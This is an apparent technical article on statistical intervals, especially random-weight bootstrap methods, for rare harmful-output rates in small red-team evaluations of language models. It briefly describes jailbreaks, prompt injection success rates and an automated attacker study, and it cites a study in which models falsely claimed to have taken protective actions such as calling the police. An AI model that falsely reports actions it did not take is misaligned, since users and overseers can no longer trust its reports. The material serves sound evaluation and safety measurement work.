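# Random-weight bootstrap intervals for rare harmful outputs in small red-team evaluations

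## The failure rate in a red-team evaluation and what an interval for it must do

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out whether it will produce harmful output. Testers ask a language model for things it should refuse, such as help with a cyberattack, and often disguise the request with a jailbreak, a wording or encoding meant to get past the refusal. A person or a second model then grades each response. The share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate, which now appears routinely in papers and in system cards, the safety reports developers publish alongside new models.

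For a well-defended model, that share is small and is estimated from only a handful of successful attempts. If 3 attempts out of 300 succeed, the observed rate is 1%, but a repeat of the same evaluation could well show one success or five. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates. The bootstrap, a popular way to compute that range, recomputes the estimate on many artificial samples drawn from the data. When successes are rare, some of those samples contain none. The random-weight bootstrap keeps every observation in every recomputation and varies only how much each one counts. How much this helps depends on what an interval for a rare event must do.

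### Three failures in 300 attempts

Suppose testers have a list of harmful requests and a list of jailbreak templates. For each attempt, they draw one request and one template at random, take one response from the model at fixed settings, and grade it by a single rule. They make n = 300 attempts and observe x = 3 failures, where a failure is a successful attack, meaning the model's output was graded harmful. The failure rate p is the probability that an attempt drawn this way is a failure. The expected failures, np, are the average number of failures across evaluations of this size, which is 3 if p is 1% and 1.5 if p is 0.5%.

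A model has a failure rate only relative to a particular sampling procedure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a population quantity. They define that quantity by a criterion for undesirable behaviour, a distribution of harmful goals, conditions on the attacker (such as whether the attack was built against the target model or another one), and a rule for combining repeated tries at the same goal. They also distinguish the criterion from the judge that applies it, since the judge makes mistakes. An interval computed from the judge's grades does not account for those mistakes.

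Published figures show how much the rate depends on these choices. VentureBeat, drawing on the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.6, reported that a prompt injection attack (hostile instructions planted in material the model reads) succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single try in one setting without safeguards, and 78.6% of the time by the 200th try. Both rates are for the same model and attack, but an interval around the first has no bearing on the second. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) count successes only among queries that the model handled properly before the attack, and they warn that the result does not measure how common such attacks are in deployed systems. OpenAI built the test conversations in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card around cases that its earlier models had handled badly, and cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production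 traffic". Likewise, p in the running example describes random pairings from the two lists, not ordinary users or an expert who adapts after each refusal.

### Coverage, and why the upper limit matters most

An interval procedure takes x and n and returns a lower and an upper limit. Its coverage is the proportion of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true rate. A 95% procedure should have coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true rate is. Coverage is a property of the procedure. Once the testers have computed an interval from one evaluation, the true rate is either inside it or not, and 95% is not the probability that it is.

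A two-sided 95% interval can fall entirely below the true rate up to 2.5% of the time and entirely above it up to 2.5% of the time. A one-sided 95% limit allows all 5% of misses on one side. For 3 failures in 300, the exact method described below gives a two-sided upper limit of 2.89% and a one-sided upper limit of 2.56%. Readers can't tell whether a reported upper limit is one-sided or two-sided if it isn't labeled.

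Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly needs the upper limit, because the two kinds of miss have different consequences. If the true rate is above the interval, the developer ships a model that fails more often than anyone believed. If it is below, the developer has been too cautious and may have paid for unnecessary testing. The gap between the estimate and the upper limit is also large in absolute terms. Over a million attempts of the same kind, a 1% rate means 10,000 failures and a 2.89% rate means 28,900. The lower limit is useful for other purposes, such as showing that a new model is worse than an agreed threshold. But a single correctly graded failure already proves that p is above zero, and the lower limit often adds nothing more to a release decision.

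### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, or exact interval, works by asking which true rates the data rule out. If attempts are independent and share the rate p, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution. The upper limit is the rate at which seeing 3 or fewer failures would have a probability of only 2.5%. Any higher rate would make so low a count more surprising still. The lower limit is the rate at which seeing 3 or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%. For a general count x and a two-sided level 1 − α, the limits solve

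P(X ≥ x | lower) = α/2 and P(X ≤ x | upper) = α/2.

No search is necessary, because a standard distribution gives the answers directly. Imagine that each attempt carries a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the attempt fails if its number is at most p. At least x attempts fail exactly when the x-th smallest of the n numbers is at most p. The x-th smallest of n such numbers follows the beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1. The two equations therefore become quantiles:

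- lower limit: the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)
- upper limit: the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

With 3 failures in 300 attempts, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(3, 298) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(4, 297), so the interval runs from 0.21% to 2.89%. With no failures, the lower limit is zero by convention.

For rare events there is a simpler version. When p is small and n is large, the count behaves almost like a Poisson variable, whose distribution depends only on its mean λ = np, the expected failures. The condition for the upper limit becomes

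e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025,

which gives λ = 8.77. The matching condition for the lower limit gives 0.62. Dividing by 300 yields 0.21% to 2.92%, nearly the exact answer. Before that division the number of attempts has played no part, so three observed failures are compatible with anything from 0.62 to 8.77 expected ones, in an evaluation of 300 attempts or of 30,000.

The exact interval's coverage is at least the stated level for every n and every p, and often exceeds it. Because counts are whole numbers, a 95% interval cannot be made to miss exactly 5% of the time, so the procedure makes it wider to keep misses below that. At a true rate of 1% with 300 attempts, the interval contains the true rate in 98.9% of evaluations. The guarantee requires independent attempts, and attempts that share a template are not independent.

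### Where the normal approximation breaks

The textbook interval for a proportion is p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, where p̂ = x/n is the observed rate and the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. For the running example, the standard error is 0.57% and the interval runs from −0.13% to 2.13%.

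The negative lower limit is a visible fault. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) state in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the interval extends below zero whenever the observed rate is less than 1/(1 + n/z²), with z = 1.96 at the 95% level. At n = 300 that threshold is 1.26%, so one, two or three failures produce a negative limit.

A reader can cut the interval off at zero without losing anything. The upper limit is a more serious problem because, at 2.13%, it is well below the exact 2.89%. The standard error is computed from the same small count as the estimate, so an evaluation that has few failures by chance gives both a low rate and a short interval. If the true rate is 1%, an evaluation with one failure gives an interval that ends at 0.99%, just below the true rate, and one with no failures gives an interval of zero width at zero. These two outcomes occur in about 20% of evaluations,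 and overall coverage is 80%. Nearly all the misses are in the dangerous direction, with the true rate above the upper limit.

In a simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each one at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval did so 92.5% of the time. That shortfall looks mild beside 80% because of how the true accuracies were spread. Only about 3% of accuracies drawn this way correspond to a failure rate below 3%, so the average mostly reflects models that fail often, and it understates how often the interval misses the true rate in red-team data.

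### The ordinary bootstrap and the percentile interval

The ordinary bootstrap replaces formulas with repetition. Applied to the running example, it goes as follows.

1. Write down the 300 grades, 3 of them failures and 297 not.
2. Draw 300 grades from this list at random with replacement, so that some attempts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Compute the failure rate in this resample.
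4. Repeat the drawing and the computation many times (Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples).
5. Sort the resulting rates and read off the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. These two numbers are the percentile interval.

The bootstrap is appealing because it is more general than the exact interval, which handles only a single rate from independent attempts. The bootstrap recipe stays the same if step 3 instead computes a ratio of two models' failure rates, an average severity score or a regression coefficient.

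The percentile interval for a single rate can be computed without simulation. Each draw in step 2 picks a failure with probability 3/300, so the number of failures in a resample is binomial with n = 300 and a rate of 1%. The 2.5% quantile of that distribution is 0 failures, because about one resample in twenty contains none, and the 97.5% quantile is 7. The percentile interval therefore runs from 0% to 2.33%.

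The data rule out the percentile interval's lower limit. Its upper limit is too low because the bootstrap treats the observed 1% as the true rate and shows how much counts would vary around it. The exact interval instead includes the rates under which 3 failures would not be surprising. A true rate of 2.5% falls outside the percentile interval, yet it would produce 3 or fewer failures in 5.7% of evaluations, which is too often to rule it out at this level.

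Evaluations with no failures reduce coverage even more. Every resample from 300 harmless grades is also 300 harmless grades, so the percentile interval collapses to the single point zero, just as the normal interval does. If the true rate is 0.5%, 22% of evaluations of this size will have no failures, so both procedures can cover the true rate at most 78% of the time. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the bootstrap also fell well short of its nominal coverage in small samples. They found the same for the F1 score, a measure of classification quality that is not a simple average, so the bootstrap's applicability to many kinds of statistics does not guarantee correct coverage.

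### Which intervals evaluators report

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two other intervals for a single rate. The Wilson interval also relies on a normal approximation, but it computes the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one, so it never collapses to zero width or extends below zero. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and takes quantiles of the posterior, Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian method to graded rubrics with more than two outcomes. For 3 failures in 300, the candidates compare as follows.

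| 95% two-sided interval | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.13% | 2.13% |
| Ordinary bootstrap, percentile | 0% | 2.33% |
| Exact | 0.21% | 2.89% |
| Poisson approximation | 0.21% | 2.92% |
| Wilson | 0.34% | 2.90% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.36% | 2.89% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson and Bayesian intervals to the exact one, which they consider too wide. In this example, almost all of the extra width is at the lower end. The three upper limits agree to within a hundredth of a percentage point, so a safety reader loses almost nothing by using the exact interval, which has guaranteed coverage. The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, and with 300 attempts its coverage drops to about 84% for true rates just under 0.06%. These misses occur when an evaluation has at least one failure and the lower limit is too high, which is the less dangerous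 error.

*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) gives Wilson intervals for how often eight models falsely claimed to have taken a protective action, such as calling the police. Each combination of model and scenario had 100 sessions, and many combinations produced between 0 and 3 such claims. For 2 claims in 100 sessions, the Wilson interval runs from 0.55% to 7.0% and the exact interval from 0.24% to 7.0%. The scenarios were not adversarial attacks, but red-team evaluations produce similar counts.

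Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply the exact interval to harmful output. They estimate the rate for one fixed prompt, and the randomness comes from the model's sampling. In their example, no harmful responses appeared at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the output is), and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, four appeared, and the limits jumped as the samples came in. They object that when harm is rare, getting a lower limit above zero requires a very large number of samples, and they develop a different method for the lower limit. This objection does not apply to the upper limit.

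Developers' own reports tend to be less explicit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives most percentages with a symmetric margin. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.90% of harmful requests concerning child safety, with a margin of ±0.15 percentage points. This is equivalent to a failure rate of 0.10% with limits of −0.05% and 0.25%, and the lower limit is impossible in the same way as those the normal approximation produces. The card gives no margin for earlier models that scored 100% in the same comparison, although their true failure rates could still be above zero because the set of requests was finite.

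Another result in the card appears only as a count. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries (requests with both legitimate and harmful uses) and obtained useful information on 2 of the 200. If the queries were independent draws from a defined population, the exact interval would run from 0.12% to 3.6%. Both failures were on dual-use queries, and the interval for those 100 alone would run from 0.24% to 7.0%.

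The percentile bootstrap was borrowed for red teaming from related work. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company's engineering blog, proposes it for language-model evaluations with several outputs per input, and Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated accuracy scores. Neither dealt with attacks that succeed once in a hundred tries, where a resample can easily contain none of the failures the testers found.

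## Resamples that contain no failure

The ordinary bootstrap loses failures because it draws with replacement. In the running example of 3 failures in 300 attempts, a single draw misses all three failures with probability 297/300. A resample consists of 300 independent draws, so the chance that it contains no failure is (297/300)^300, or 4.9%. For x failures in n attempts,

P(no failure in a resample) = (1 − x/n)^n.

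When x is small compared with n, this is close to e^(−x), and the number of attempts almost drops out.

| Observed failures | 100 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts | e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 13.4% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A larger evaluation reduces the share of zero-failure resamples only if it produces more failures, and testers can't choose the number of failures, x, in advance. If the true failure rate is 1%, the share averages 10.5% across evaluations of 300 attempts that have at least one failure. Most of that average comes from evaluations with only one or two failures.

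The x in the formula counts only the failures needed for a given statistic. Suppose an evaluation finds 20 failures, but only one on a translated prompt. A comparison of translated with untranslated prompts would then have no translated-prompt failure in 37% of resamples. Resampling whole groups of related observations, as the cluster bootstrap does, can also make resamples without failures more common. *ClusterBootstrap* (Deen and de Rooij, 2019) implements this method for repeated measurements on the same people. If the 300 attempts came from 30 templates with 10 attempts each, and all three failures came from one template, 36% of resamples would contain no failure, compared with 4.9% when attempts are resampled individually.

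A zero-failure resample is different from a zero-failure sample:

- Zero-failure resample: the testers observed 3 failures in 300 attempts, and one of the artificial samples contains 0.
- Zero-failure sample: the testers observed 0 failures in 300 attempts, and every artificial sample contains 0.

A resample can contain no failures even when the original sample has some, and a different way of resampling or weighting can keep them. If the original sample has no failures, for example because all 300 outputs were graded harmless, no reweighting can produce one, so a useful upper limit requires something in addition to reweighting.

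### Estimates of zero and estimates that do not exist

A resample with no failures causes no computational trouble for a plain failure rate, because 0/300 is a valid estimate. It also reflects a real possibility, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% would show no failures in 4.9% of evaluations this size.

Resamples with no failure are a problem for the percentile interval's lower limit, which is zero whenever they make up more than 2.5% of all resamples. With x observed failures, their share is about e^(−x), which is above 2.5% when x is below 3.69, so one, two or three observed failures give a lower limit of zero. Four failures in 300 attempts give a lower limit of 1/300, or 0.33%. The upper limit comes from the resamples with the most failures, so removing those with none does little to correct an upper limit that is too low.

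Other statistics have no usable value when a resample contains no failures. The logarithm of the failure rate goes to minus infinity as the rate goes to zero. Logistic regression, which models how the log odds of failure depend on features of the attempt, has a similar problem. Fitting it means choosing the coefficients that make the observed grades most probable. With no failures, pushing the predicted probabilities closer to zero always improves the fit, so no finite set of coefficients is best. Even when the resample does contain failures, the coefficient for a category without any goes to infinity. *Applications of the Fractional-Random-Weight Bootstrap* (Xu, Gotwalt and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem with company defaults.

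Suppose an older model fails on 6 of 300 attempts and a newer one on 3 of 300, so the older model's failure rate is twice the newer one's. The bootstrap resamples each model's attempts separately and divides the older model's failure rate by the newer one's. In 4.9% of the pairs of resamples, the newer model has no failures and the older one has some, which makes the ratio infinite. In about one pair in 9,000, neither model has any failures and the ratio is 0/0. Because more than 2.5% of the ratios are infinite, the upper limit of the 95% percentile interval is infinite too.

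The data support a finite upper limit on the ratio of the two models' failure rates. When failures are rare and both models get the same number of attempts, the older model's share of all failures depends only on this ratio. The older model produced 6 of the 9 failures, and the exact interval for its share is 29.9% to 92.5%, which corresponds to a ratio between 0.43 and 12.4. This interval is wide, but it excludes a ratio of 50.

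Climate scientists have the same difficulty when they estimate how much human influence has changed the probability of an extreme weather event. They run a climate model many times with and without that influence, count the events, and take the ratio of the two proportions. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2017), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, simulated 5,000 datasets for each of 100 combinations of sample size, event probability and true ratio. They had planned to include an interval based on the standard deviation of the bootstrap ratios, but could not calculate it in almost every combination because at least one ratio was zero, infinite or 0/0. With 100 model runs per scenario, the upper limits from the other bootstrap methods had coverage well below the nominal level in some cases. These coverage figures exclude datasets for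 which a method produced no limit.

### Infinite intervals from the bootstrap t

The bootstrap t method often has better coverage than the percentile interval in small samples. For each resample, it computes

t* = (resample mean − observed mean) / (standard error in the resample).

The quantiles of t* then replace the ±1.96 of the normal interval. The low quantile sets the upper limit because, if resample means often fall many standard errors below the observed mean, the observed mean may itself be that far below the true mean. The upper limit is therefore the observed mean minus the product of its standard error and the 2.5% quantile of t*. This quantile is negative, so the limit lies above the observed mean.

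A resample with no failures consists of 300 identical grades, so its standard error is zero. Its mean is below the observed mean, so t* is minus infinity. When more than 2.5% of resamples contain no failures, the 2.5% quantile of t* is minus infinity and the upper limit is plus infinity. This happens with one, two or three observed failures. Since a failure rate cannot exceed 100%, an infinite upper limit gives no information.

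With a few more failures, the limit becomes finite but erratic. For 300 attempts with 4, 5 and 6 failures, the bootstrap t upper limits are 3.3%, 4.6% and 4.3%, while the exact limits are 3.4%, 3.8% and 4.3%. A model with five failures therefore gets a higher bootstrap t limit than a model with six. This happens because t* can take only a few values in the lower tail, and the quantile jumps from one to the next.

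One-sided limits can depend on the random seed. A one-sided 95% upper limit uses the 5% quantile of t*, and with 3 failures in 300, 4.9% of resamples contain no failure, just below 5%. With unlimited resamples, the limit is 2.15%, lower than the exact one-sided limit of 2.56%. With 10,000 resamples, about 490 contain no failure on average, but in about a third of runs the number reaches 500 and the limit is infinite.

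Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, explains why textbook examples rarely show this problem. If all n observations are different, a resample has no variation only when every draw picks the same one. The probability of this is n^(1−n), or one in a billion for ten observations. Discrete data contain many ties, which make resamples without variation much more common. Owen generated 10,000 datasets at every sample size from 2 to 20. The ordinary bootstrap t gave at least one infinite interval at every size up to 19 for counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and at every size tested for counts from a more skewed geometric distribution. A typical red-team evaluation has a much larger sample, but pass-or-fail grades are the extreme case of ties, so even a few hundred attempts do not prevent the problem when failures are rare.

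Owen reports the infinite intervals without adjusting the method to avoid them, and considers the method unsuitable at any sample size where it gives an interval of infinite length. For red-team data, the number of observed failures is a better guide to suitability than the sample size.

### Discarding, patching and fixing the number of failures

Analysts often drop unusable resamples. Xu and colleagues did this for the ordinary bootstrap in a simulation of product lifetimes. With 3 expected failures per dataset, between 3% and 10% of resamples were unusable, depending on the setting, and with 8 or more, practically none were. Some software drops them automatically. For example, the R package *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2025) can produce bootstrap replicates without any positive cases if the user turns off its default settings. It then ignores these replicates and issues a warning.

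Discarding resamples that contain no failure means measuring how much the estimate varies among samples with at least one failure, rather than among all samples. With a single failure in 300 attempts, it removes 37% of the resamples and raises the average resampled rate from 0.33% to 0.53%. Every remaining resample has at least one failure, so the lower limit is 1/300, the same as the estimate, while the exact lower limit is 0.008%. For the bootstrap t with 3 failures, discarding turns the infinite two-sided upper limit into 2.15%, well below the exact 2.89% and almost the same as the normal approximation's 2.13%. The limit is finite only because the analyst has removed the evidence that it should be higher. Paciorek and colleagues write that dropping such samples "has no clear justification", and these results support that view.

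Another fix is to add a small constant to the counts. *Mastering an Accurate and Generalizable Simulation-Based Method to Obtain Bias-corrected Point Estimates* (2025) does this for odds ratios. It draws the number of events in each group from a binomial distribution, which is equivalent to the ordinary bootstrap for binary data. When a draw contains a zero count, the example code adds 0.5 to all the counts in that draw, and the text notes that some analysts may prefer to add 1.

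The choice of constant can determine the result. If a resample contains no failures for the newer model and six for the older one, the ratio is 7 with a constant of 1, 13 with a constant of 0.5, and 61 with a constant of 0.1. Nothing in the data justifies choosing one constant over another. The repairs give the following 95% percentile intervals for the comparison of 6 and 3 failures.

| Treatment of resamples with a zero count | Lower limit | Upper limit |
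|---|---|---|
| Keep the infinite ratios | 0.5 | infinite |
| Discard | 0.5 | 8 |
| Add 1 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Add 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Add 0.1 | 0.5 | 61 |
| Resample failures and non-failures separately | 2 | 2 |
| Exact interval for the split of nine failures | 0.43 | 12.4 |

The result for the constant 0.5 is close to the exact one by luck. About half of the resamples in which the newer model has no failures give values above the 97.5% quantile, so the limit falls in the middle of the values that the constant created. Software that enters a fixed number when a fit fails has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues mention JMP Pro, a statistical program that can assign an estimate as large as 10,000. If that happens in more than 2.5% of resamples, the upper limit is the placeholder value.

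A stratified bootstrap resamples failures and non-failures separately, so every resample contains a failure. In the running example, each resample has exactly 3 failures and 297 non-failures, so its failure rate is always 1% and the interval runs from 1% to 1%. The rate is uncertain mainly because another evaluation could have found one failure or six, and this method holds that number fixed. The ratio in the table is always 2 for the same reason. This is the worst of the repairs for a failure rate, even though it produces no warnings or infinite values.

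The stratified bootstrap is popular because it suits problems other than estimating how common failures are. When *pROC* bootstraps the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a score separates two classes, it stratifies by default. If an automated monitor gives every response a harmfulness score, this area is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The measure doesn't depend on how common harmful responses are, so fixing their number in each resample causes no problem. *Predicting congenital heart defects*, a comparison of classifiers on medical data, describes stratification as a common way to make sure that resamples include enough of the rare class, which is also a different goal from estimating how common that class is.

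Even where stratification is appropriate, three failures provide little variety. One in nine stratified resamples contains the same harmful response three times, so an interval for the monitor's performance can depend heavily on which three responses the testers happened to find.

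## Reweighting every observation instead of resampling

Drawing 300 attempts with replacement has the same effect as keeping all 300 and giving each one a whole-number weight, equal to the number of times it came up. An attempt that came up twice has weight 2, and one that never came up has weight 0. If vᵢ is the weight of attempt i, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure rate in the resample is

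(v₁y₁ + … + vₙyₙ) / (v₁ + … + vₙ).

These weights add up to n and follow a multinomial distribution in which every attempt has a 1/n chance on each draw. Each weight has mean 1 and variance (n − 1)/n, and is zero about 37% of the time. If every failed attempt gets a weight of zero, the resample contains no failures. The random-weight bootstrap uses the same formula but replaces the counts with positive fractions.

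Xu and colleagues compare the two kinds of weights using the volumes of 15 pine trees. The largest tree appeared seven times in one of three ordinary resamples and not at all in the other two. In three sets of fractional weights, its weights were 1.95, 0.12 and 1.92. The tree's influence still varies a great deal with fractional weights, but it is never excluded.

### One draw by hand

The standard version starts from exponential random variables with mean 1. These are positive numbers, mostly small and occasionally large. A computer can produce one by taking minus the natural logarithm of a random number between 0 and 1. For n attempts, the procedure is:

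1. Draw n exponential variables, one per attempt.
2. Divide each by their sum, so that the n shares add up to 1.
3. Compute the estimate with these shares as weights. For a failure rate, this means adding up the shares of the failed attempts.
4. Repeat several thousand times and read the interval from the quantiles of the estimates.

The shares follow the uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing the total among the n attempts equally likely. Multiplying each share by n gives weights that average 1, like the counts in an ordinary resample.

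Suppose testers make ten attempts and only the seventh is a failure. The table shows one ordinary resample and one set of random weights.

| Attempt | Count in an ordinary resample | Exponential draw | Weight (10 × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.64 | 3.30 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 7 (failure) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
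| 8 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 10 | 8.00 | 10.00 |

The failed attempt has a weight of 0.32 out of a total of 8.00, so the weighted failure rate is 4%. The ordinary resample doesn't include the failed attempt, so its rate is 0%, which happens in 35% of ordinary resamples from these data. Another set of exponential draws might give the failed attempt a weight of 2.10 out of 10.50, for a rate of 20%. Over many such sets, the weighted rates average 10%, the same as the observed rate.

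### What positive weights guarantee

Every attempt gets a positive weight, so the weighted failure rate is always above zero if the data contain at least one failure, and always below 100% if they also contain a harmless attempt. This is true for any number of attempts. With at least one failure, the logarithm of the rate is therefore always finite, and so is the ratio of two models' rates if each model failed at least once.

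A positive rate can still be tiny. In the ten-attempt example, about 0.9% of draws put the rate below 0.1%.

Positive weights keep every failure, but they do not guarantee coverage. In the running example of 3 failures in 300 attempts, random weights between 0.99 and 1.01 would make every weighted rate almost exactly 1%, so the interval would have almost no width.

A simulation of product lifetimes by Xu and colleagues shows the difference between these two properties. They used a Weibull distribution, a standard model of time to failure, with 10,000 datasets per setting and 2,000 sets of weights per dataset. Random weights produced a usable estimate every time. But with 10 or fewer expected failures, nominal 95% upper bounds on the Weibull shape parameter covered the true value less than 95% of the time, and the ordinary bootstrap had about the same coverage. They kept only datasets whose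 parameters they could estimate before reweighting, so these coverage figures exclude datasets with no failures.

### Choosing the weights

The variance of the weights determines how wide the interval is. If the weights add up to n and each has variance V, the standard deviation of the weighted failure rate is

√(V p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)).

Multinomial weights have variance (n − 1)/n, which makes the standard deviation equal to the usual standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). Dirichlet weights have variance (n − 1)/(n + 1), which replaces the n under the root with n + 1. For one failure in ten attempts, switching from multinomial to Dirichlet weights lowers the standard deviation from 9.5 to 9.0 percentage points. For 3 failures in 300, it lowers the standard deviation by less than 0.2% of its value.

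According to JMP (2020), the statistical program JMP Pro removes this difference by drawing the weights from a gamma distribution with shape (n − 1)/n. Rubin's original method uses shape 1, which is the exponential distribution. Gamma draws with shape a, rescaled to add up to n, have variance (n − 1)/(na + 1). When a is (n − 1)/n, the denominator is n, so the variance is (n − 1)/n, the same as for multinomial weights.

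Other families keep the mean and variance at 1 but change the shape of the distribution. Owen compares most of the following ones.

| Weights | How to draw one weight before rescaling | Skewness | Chance of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | Number of times the attempt comes up | About 1 | About 37% |
| Uniform Dirichlet | Exponential with mean 1 | 2 | None |
| JMP | Gamma with shape (n − 1)/n | About 2 | None |
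| Mammen | 2.62 with probability 27.6%, otherwise 0.38 | 1 | None |
| Beta | 4 × Beta(1/2, 3/2) | 1 | None |
| Power | (2 + √2) × Beta(√2 − 1, 1) | 0.83 | None |
| Poisson | Poisson with mean 1 | 1 | 37% |

Poisson weights are convenient when data arrive in a stream, because each weight is independent of the others. But they can be zero, so a draw can exclude every observed failure. With three observed failures, this happens in 5.0% of draws, about as often as in the ordinary bootstrap.

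Skewness has a large effect when failures are few. With 3 failures in 300 attempts, the weighted rate is roughly the sum of the three failures' weights divided by 300, and the 297 harmless attempts do not smooth that sum. Exponential weights give the rate a skewness of about 1.1, compared with 0.6 for ordinary resampling, so the upper tail is longer even though the standard deviation is nearly the same.

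Among the strictly positive families, Mammen weights are the least suitable for a handful of failures. Each weight takes one of only two values, so the sum of three weights can take only four values. In the running example, the weighted rates cluster around 0.4%, 1.1%, 1.9% and 2.6%, and a small change in the data can move a quantile from one cluster to the next.

### Rubin's posterior and the large-sample theory

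Rubin proposed exponential weights in *The Bayesian Bootstrap* (1981). The ordinary bootstrap simulates how an estimate would vary across repeated samples, while Rubin's version simulates a posterior distribution for the probabilities of the observed outcomes. The posterior describes which probabilities are plausible given a prior and the data, and each set of shares is one draw from it. For a failure rate, the posterior is a beta distribution.

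*Applications of the Bayesian Bootstrap in Finite Population Inference* explains that the prior behind these weights amounts to giving zero probability to any value not in the sample. Rubin wrote that both kinds of bootstrap rest on "somewhat peculiar model assumptions" and advised against using either without asking whether those assumptions are reasonable. In *Bayesian and Empirical Bayesian Bootstrapping*, Hjort (1991) developed a version with a less extreme prior. If that prior stays fixed as the sample grows, results from Hjort's version and Rubin's agree to first order, so the choice of prior matters most in small samples.

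Later work justified the weights without the Bayesian interpretation. *A Large Sample Study of the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Lo, 1987) gave a large-sample argument for means and variances. Newton extended the method to parametric models in *The weighted likelihood bootstrap and an algorithm for prepivoting*, and Newton and Raftery published this extension in 1994. Their weighted likelihood bootstrap multiplies each observation's contribution to the log-likelihood by its random weight and maximizes the total, so it also applies to regression.

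Jin, Ying and Wei showed in 2001 that independent, positive, continuous weights work in large samples if their standard deviation equals their mean, whether or not they are exponential. This condition rules out the nearly constant weights described above. It also rules out weights spread evenly between 0 and 2, which have a mean of 1 but a standard deviation of 0.58. These evenly spread weights would produce an interval only 58% as wide as it should be in a large sample.

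Xu and colleagues study maximum likelihood estimates from lifetime data in which some units have not yet failed. They prove that if the ordinary estimate θ̂ converges to the true value θ as n grows, so does the weighted estimate θ*. They also prove that, given the data, the distribution of √n(θ* − θ̂) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely one observation lets us estimate the parameter. Under mild conditions, √n(θ̂ − θ) has the same limit, so the variation produced by the weights can be used to approximate the unknown sampling error. For a single failure rate p, 1/I(p) is p(1 − p).

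Both results describe the limit as n goes to infinity with the parameters fixed. At a fixed failure rate, the expected number of failures also goes to infinity. Three failures are far from that limit, whether they come from 300 attempts or 30,000. It would take about 100 failures to bring the skewness of the weighted rate down to 0.2.

As the sample size n grows, the error in one-sided coverage typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a first-order accurate method and 1/n for a second-order accurate one. The weighted likelihood bootstrap is first-order accurate. In *Generalized bootstrap for estimating equations* (2005), Chatterjee and Bose studied a broad class of methods that includes both ordinary resampling and random weights. They obtained second-order accuracy only after correcting for bias and studentizing, which means dividing each deviation by its own estimated standard error.

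### Positive weights in the bootstrap t

The bootstrap t studentizes every replicate, and its ordinary version gives infinite upper limits with one, two or three failures in 300 attempts. Owen replaces the counts with continuous weights. If r* is the weighted failure rate and p̂ the observed one, the statistic for pass-or-fail grades becomes

t* = √n (r* − p̂) / √(r*(1 − r*)).

The denominator is zero only if r* is 0 or 1. Strictly positive weights rule out both values when the data contain at least one failure and one harmless attempt, so the interval is finite.

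Owen recommends Beta(1/2, 3/2) weights because they are often very close to zero. The ordinary bootstrap t seems to get much of its good coverage from resamples that leave out extreme observations, and near-zero weights have a similar effect without removing any observation completely. The beta weights also have a skewness of 1, which meets a known requirement for second-order accuracy that exponential weights do not meet.

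Only part of Owen's theory applies to two-valued data. Under one theorem, the average of t*² over the random weights is finite if each of the two values appears at least three times. Three failures in 300 attempts just meet this condition, but one or two do not. The second-order accuracy result also requires the Cramér condition, which excludes data confined to evenly spaced values, such as grades of 0 and 1.

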